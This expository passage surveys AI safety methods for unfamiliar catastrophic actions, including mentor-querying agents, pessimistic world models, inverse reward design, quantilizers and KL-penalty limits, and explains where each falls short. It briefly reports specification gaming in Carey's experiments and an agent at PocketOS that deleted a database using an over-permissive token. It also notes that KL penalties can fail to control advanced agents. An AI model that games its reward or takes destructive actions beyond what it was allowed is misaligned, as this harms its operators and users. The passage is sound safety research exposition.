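All of these methods can miss an isolated failure. Suppose two models have the same final layer and the same internal activity on every input except one, which makes only the second model produce a disastrous output. Unless the random sample includes that input, QLD and GA-AMLS receive identical data from both models, so they have no basis for giving the second a higher risk. Importance sampling can tell the models apart only if its search reaches that exact input, and the gradients at neighbouring inputs, where the models behave identically,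 don't point towards it.

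## Acting safely without predicting the catastrophe

The household robot doesn't need to know what water does to burning oil if it never pours water on a fire it doesn't understand. An agent can ask a person, assume the worst, stay close to what people normally do, or obey fixed limits. None of these methods requires a correct value for the unseen action, but each requires the agent to know something else in advance.

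### Asking a mentor

In the model that Plaut and colleagues use, each payoff is the chance of getting through one step without a catastrophe, so the agent's chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of the payoffs:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $y_t$ is the action. A payoff of 0.9999 looks excellent, but after 10,000 such steps the chance of having avoided catastrophe is only 37 percent. Most learning theory asks only for the average mistake to shrink. Here the whole gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's has to approach zero as $T$ grows, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. The agent never observes payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions.

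In general, no agent can achieve both goals. The proof divides a line of situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in the next. With 10,000 sections, a million steps, a slope limit $L$ of 1 and 1,000 questions, the agent asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of one in 40,000. After about 450,000 of them, the agent has a one-in-77,000 chance of having avoided catastrophe, while the mentor would have avoided it with certainty.

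Each mistake in this example carries a risk of at most one in 20,000, so the negative result is about small risks that accumulate, not isolated catastrophes.

The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One such class contains every rule of the form "use a lid if the fuel is more than a certain percentage fat". At each step, the algorithm does roughly the following:

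1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weight when the policy disagrees with the mentor.
2. With a small probability, it asks the mentor and updates the weights.
3. Otherwise, it draws a policy according to the weights and looks up the action that the policy proposes.
4. It finds the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is farther away than a set limit, it asks the mentor and records the answer.
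5. If the recorded situation is close enough, it takes the action.

The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance test limits how much each mistake can lower the chance of getting through a step. If the distance limit is 0.01 and $L$ is 1, a wrong action lowers that chance by at most one percentage point.

### Smoothness returns in the familiarity test

The distance test relies on local generalization, the assumption that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Suppose the fires in the fire table lie one unit apart and the mentor has put water on the burning log. With a distance limit of 1.5, the burning oil counts as familiar, so the robot may pour water on it. With a limit of 0.5, the robot asks the mentor about the oil, but also about the paper. The algorithm doesn't need $L$ as an input, but the bound on its risk grows in proportion to $L$.

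Plaut and colleagues prove that a simple class of policies is not enough without this assumption. In their example, the mentor takes the same action everywhere except in one thin section, and departing from the mentor's choice is always fatal. If there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks in 1,000 of them, it has a 90 percent chance of missing the exception. Over a million steps, it will visit that section about 100 times. The catastrophic action there is isolated, and the agent has no way to know when to ask.

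So the agent still relies on smoothness, but it needs less from it. A value learner has to work out that pouring water on burning oil is terrible, while an agent that can ask only has to notice that burning oil is unlike the fires it knows. If it treats an irrelevant difference as important, it asks an unnecessary question rather than causing a kitchen fire.

Plaut and colleagues defend the assumption in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, they argue, a good description would not treat the two spots as similar. That is true, but someone has to know about the jump to choose such a description, as with the column for lethal drug pairs. They also reply that the agent needs only the distance to the nearest relevant case, not the description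 itself. They acknowledge that this amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

The other drawback is the number of questions, which grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ in the 2025 version, where $n$ is how many numbers describe a situation. The table ignores constants.

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of a million steps on which the agent asks |
|---|---|
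| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

With ten numbers, the share would take about $10^{44}$ steps to fall to 1 percent. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of steps.

The mentor, like the person who blocks an agent's actions, has to recognize the danger. The mentor also has to answer quickly, because a pan fire may spread before the mentor responds.

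### When a mistake changes everything afterwards

The first model compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations and counts only catastrophes. In the 2025 version, actions can change the future permanently, and the agent must also earn reward.

In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, every action is equally good once the agent is in Hell, so judging the agent only from its current state would not reveal the mistake of going there. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor from the same state, let each follow its own path, and compare their total rewards. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's total is lower by almost the maximum possible amount.

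They then prove that an algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the first model also earns reward in the second. If its total shortfall in payoffs is at most $R$ in every version of the first model that meets their assumptions, its total reward in the second is at most $(T+1)R$ below the mentor's. For $T$ = 1 million steps and $R = 0.01$, that is about 10,000, or 1 percent of the highest possible total. The agent can therefore earn nearly as much per step as the mentor while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps, without ever restarting from a safe state.

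Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It assumes perfect distances and an agent that can observe everything relevant about its situation. So it could not help the medical program with a patient who takes drug C and doesn't mention it.

### Assuming the worst about the unfamiliar

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, replace the distance test with a collection of world models. Each model has a weight that reflects how well it has predicted the agent's experience. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds a fraction $\beta$, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them:

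$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models it has taken and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true. Values lie between 0 and 1.

The table applies this to a burning pan, with invented weights and values.

| Action | Water puts out every fire (weight 90%) | Water spreads burning liquids (8%) | Covering this fire causes an explosion (2%) |
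|---|---|---|---|
| Pour water | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Cover it | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Leave it alone | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An agent that averaged over the models would pour water. A pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.85$ would too, because the first model's weight alone exceeds $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent also considers the second model and covers the pan. With $\beta = 0.99$, it considers all three and leaves the fire burning.

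To avoid such paralysis, the agent can let a mentor decide. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor. At $\beta = 0.99$, drawing the first world and a mentor who covers the pan would give 0.7, compared with the agent's worst case of 0.3, so the agent would defer unless the margin was 0.4 or more.

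Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. Their safety theorem says that for any event that has never happened before and is simple enough for the agent's class of models, a high enough $\beta$ makes it very likely that the agent will never cause that event for the first time. The theorem holds even if nobody has named the event or knows that it is bad.

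A twin of the true model could make the same predictions until water first meets burning oil, and then predict the lowest possible reward forever. Until water meets the oil, the data can't lower the twin's weight relative to the true model's. The same fact made the two-worlds proof discouraging for value learners, but here it protects the agent. If the twin starts with a thousandth of the true model's weight, an agent with $\beta$ above about 0.999 will keep taking it into account.

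The same reasoning makes the agent wary of harmless actions that are new, such as using a new brand of pan. A mentor can remove this wariness by doing the action once. The starting weights also favor simpler models. If every extra bit of description halves a model's weight, a twin whose event takes 20 extra bits to describe gets about a millionth of the true model's weight. To take that twin into account, the agent needs a $\beta$ of about 0.999999, and at that level it must also guard against a great many other unlikely models.

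Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their agent avoids this by ignoring the least probable models and deferring to the mentor, but its beliefs can't be computed in general. They hope practical approximations will preserve the guarantees. Ensembles of networks are one candidate, but an ensemble contains only the models that training produced, so it may not include one that predicts the disaster.

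They also think a mentor who chooses actions has an advantage over one who only blocks them, as in the experiments with learned blockers. A mentor may not recognize that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have taken those actions.

### A reward that never mentioned lava

Sometimes a person writes the reward by hand and forgets something. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that has to cross a landscape. The designer chose the rewards with dirt and grass in mind, but the robot later enters a landscape that also contains lava. If it follows the written reward literally, it may treat lava as neutral and walk through it.

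The proposed method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the original landscape. If $w$ is the true reward and $\tilde w$ the written one, it assumes that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto e^{\eta\,V_w(\tilde w)}$$

where $V_w(\tilde w)$ is how good the true reward judges the robot's behaviour in the original landscape to be when the robot follows $\tilde w$. The constant $\eta$ says how careful the designer was. Since the original landscape had no lava, the reward for lava doesn't affect $V_w$. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

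A cautious robot can plan for the worst plausible reward. If each step has a reward of −1, a six-step route across three squares of lava totals −6 when lava is neutral, and a twelve-step detour totals −12. But if each lava square could add anything from −10 to 10, the short route could total as little as −36, so the robot takes the detour. If the lava is actually harmless, the detour adds six unnecessary steps.

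The robot needs to know which features the designer had in mind, and its description needs a feature for lava. This is a problem for water on burning oil, because the designer may have considered water and burning oil separately but not together. If the robot's reward adds up separate features, none of them is new and the robot has no reason for caution. The designer could add a feature for every combination, but 100 features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and a robot that avoided every new combination could hardly act. The designer therefore has to decide which differences matter, much as Plaut and colleagues need a measure of distance.

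### Choosing from what people normally do

A quantilizer reduces the danger without identifying unfamiliar situations. Taylor (2016) proposed it as an alternative to an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value. It starts from a base distribution $D$, such as the actions a person might take, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, ranked by estimated value. With $q = 0.01$, one could draw 10,000 actions from $D$, keep the 100 with the highest estimates and choose one of those at random. Cross and colleagues recommend this kind of limit on optimization to protect against false peaks.

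The guarantee follows from how often a quantilizer can take any one action, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows. An action inside the top fraction has its probability divided by $q$, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. An action outside has probability zero, and one on the boundary falls somewhere between. If $Q(a)$ is the quantilizer's probability of taking action $a$, then $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

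$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}$$

The expected cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. The proof doesn't use the estimated values or the size of the cost, so the bound holds for missed dips, false peaks and harms that nobody has considered. *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work by MIRI, where Taylor was a research fellow, adds that quantilizing is the best strategy with this protection.

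If each catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and any other outcome as 0, the bound limits the probability of catastrophe. If the base distribution causes a catastrophe once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ causes one at most once in 10,000. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the quantilizer's chance of causing at least one catastrophe can still reach 63 percent, compared with 1 percent for the base distribution. To keep the quantilizer's chance at 1 percent, the base risk would have to be one in 100 million per decision.

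So the protection depends on how rarely people make the mistake. The table shows how often the robot would pour water on a burning pan if it gave water the highest estimated value.

| People who pour water | Robot with $q = 0.1$ | Robot with $q = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 10% | 100% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% |

If one person in 100 pours water, the top 1 percent of actions consists entirely of pouring water. A base distribution taken from firefighters would be much safer than one taken from the public.

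### Repeated decisions and imperfect imitation

Small departures from normal behaviour can also combine. If a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, and a person takes each step once in 100 times, the person causes the disaster once in a million times. But if those steps have the highest estimated values, an agent that quantilizes each step separately with $q = 0.01$ takes all three every time. Quantilizing the whole plan would limit the risk to one in 10,000, but the agent would then have to rank complete plans.

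MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm. But it assumes that the harms of different decisions are independent, which isn't true in the three-step disaster.

The base distribution also has to describe accurately what people would do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study language models trained with a KL penalty for moving away from a base model that predicts human behaviour. They prove that the penalty can fail to control an advanced agent if the base model is a Bayesian imitation of a trusted person. They also found signs of this problem in an experiment with a language model.

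The burning pan shows how relying on an imitator can weaken the protection. An imitator that has watched people put water on many ordinary fires, but has never seen a pan fire, might assign a 50 percent probability to pouring water on one, even though those people would do so only once in a million times. Making the action certain then adds only 0.7 units of KL divergence instead of 13.8. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would offer no protection either. Cohen and colleagues propose the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do", which rules out any action that the trusted person might not take. The robot then could not pour water while it was unsure whether the person would.

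A quantilizer might also hand its task to a more powerful optimizer. According to MIRI's summary, it will avoid doing so if such delegation would be bizarre under the base distribution. The bound implies that a quantilizer delegates at most $1/q$ times as often as a person would. It is less clear how to train one, and a reply to a reader's comment on Forethought's newsletter calls this an open problem. The method with 10,000 draws works only if someone can sample human actions accurately and estimate the value of each.

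Carey tested quantilizers on three games with misleading rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although its real task was to move forward without falling. Agents that maximized the misleading reward did badly at the real task in all three games, and quantilizers did better. But only the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ in the hopping game did substantially better than imitation of human players. In the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, so the evidence that they improve on human behaviour is weak.

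Carey also explains that the guarantee is useful when everything the estimated values leave out is harmful, because a low average hidden loss among the demonstrators then limits the quantilizer's loss. But if one in 100 human actions has a hidden value of −1,000 and another one in 100 has a hidden value of 1,000, the average is zero, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ may choose only the harmful ones. *When to use quantilization* argues that large hidden benefits and harms are both realistic for a fully general, autonomous agent. In that case, only imitation has a guarantee, and an agent that only imitates people cannot choose better actions than they do.

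### Prohibitions and reversible actions

A developer who knows about a hazard can forbid the action that causes it. A rule against putting water on burning liquids needs no value estimate, and no expected benefit can outweigh it. But someone must think of the hazard first, and Cohen and Hutter argue that hard-coding every bad outcome is infeasible in a sufficiently complex environment.

The wording can also be too narrow or too broad, like the rules the robot might infer from watching a cook. An agent may fail to apply a rule to a case it doesn't mention, as may have happened at PocketOS.

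Developers can reduce this problem by enforcing limits outside the agent. If an access token only allows changes to web domains, an agent that misunderstands its instructions still can't use that token to delete a database. Developers don't have to foresee why the agent might try, but they do have to know everything the token allows. PocketOS didn't know everything its token allowed.

Another broad rule is to prefer actions that the agent can undo. The simulated Mars rover, which needed a certified path back from every state, followed such a rule. Plaut and colleagues describe a method by Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) that learns which changes are reversible from the order of events. If one state always comes before another, as paper does before ash, the method treats the change as irreversible. The method has no formal guarantee on the agent's performance.

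The agent also has to predict whether an unfamiliar action is reversible. A robot that has only seen water make floors wet may conclude that pouring water is always reversible. Many useful actions, such as cooking a meal, can't be undone, and leaving a fire alone can be as irreversible as fighting it.

Changing the environment often helps more than improving the prediction. If a hosting provider keeps deleted data for 30 days in a place the agent can't reach, deleting the wrong database becomes a recoverable mistake, even if the agent doesn't know what the database was worth. This uses more storage, and private data takes longer to disappear. It works only where someone can make a copy or delay the consequences, so it can't protect a kitchen.
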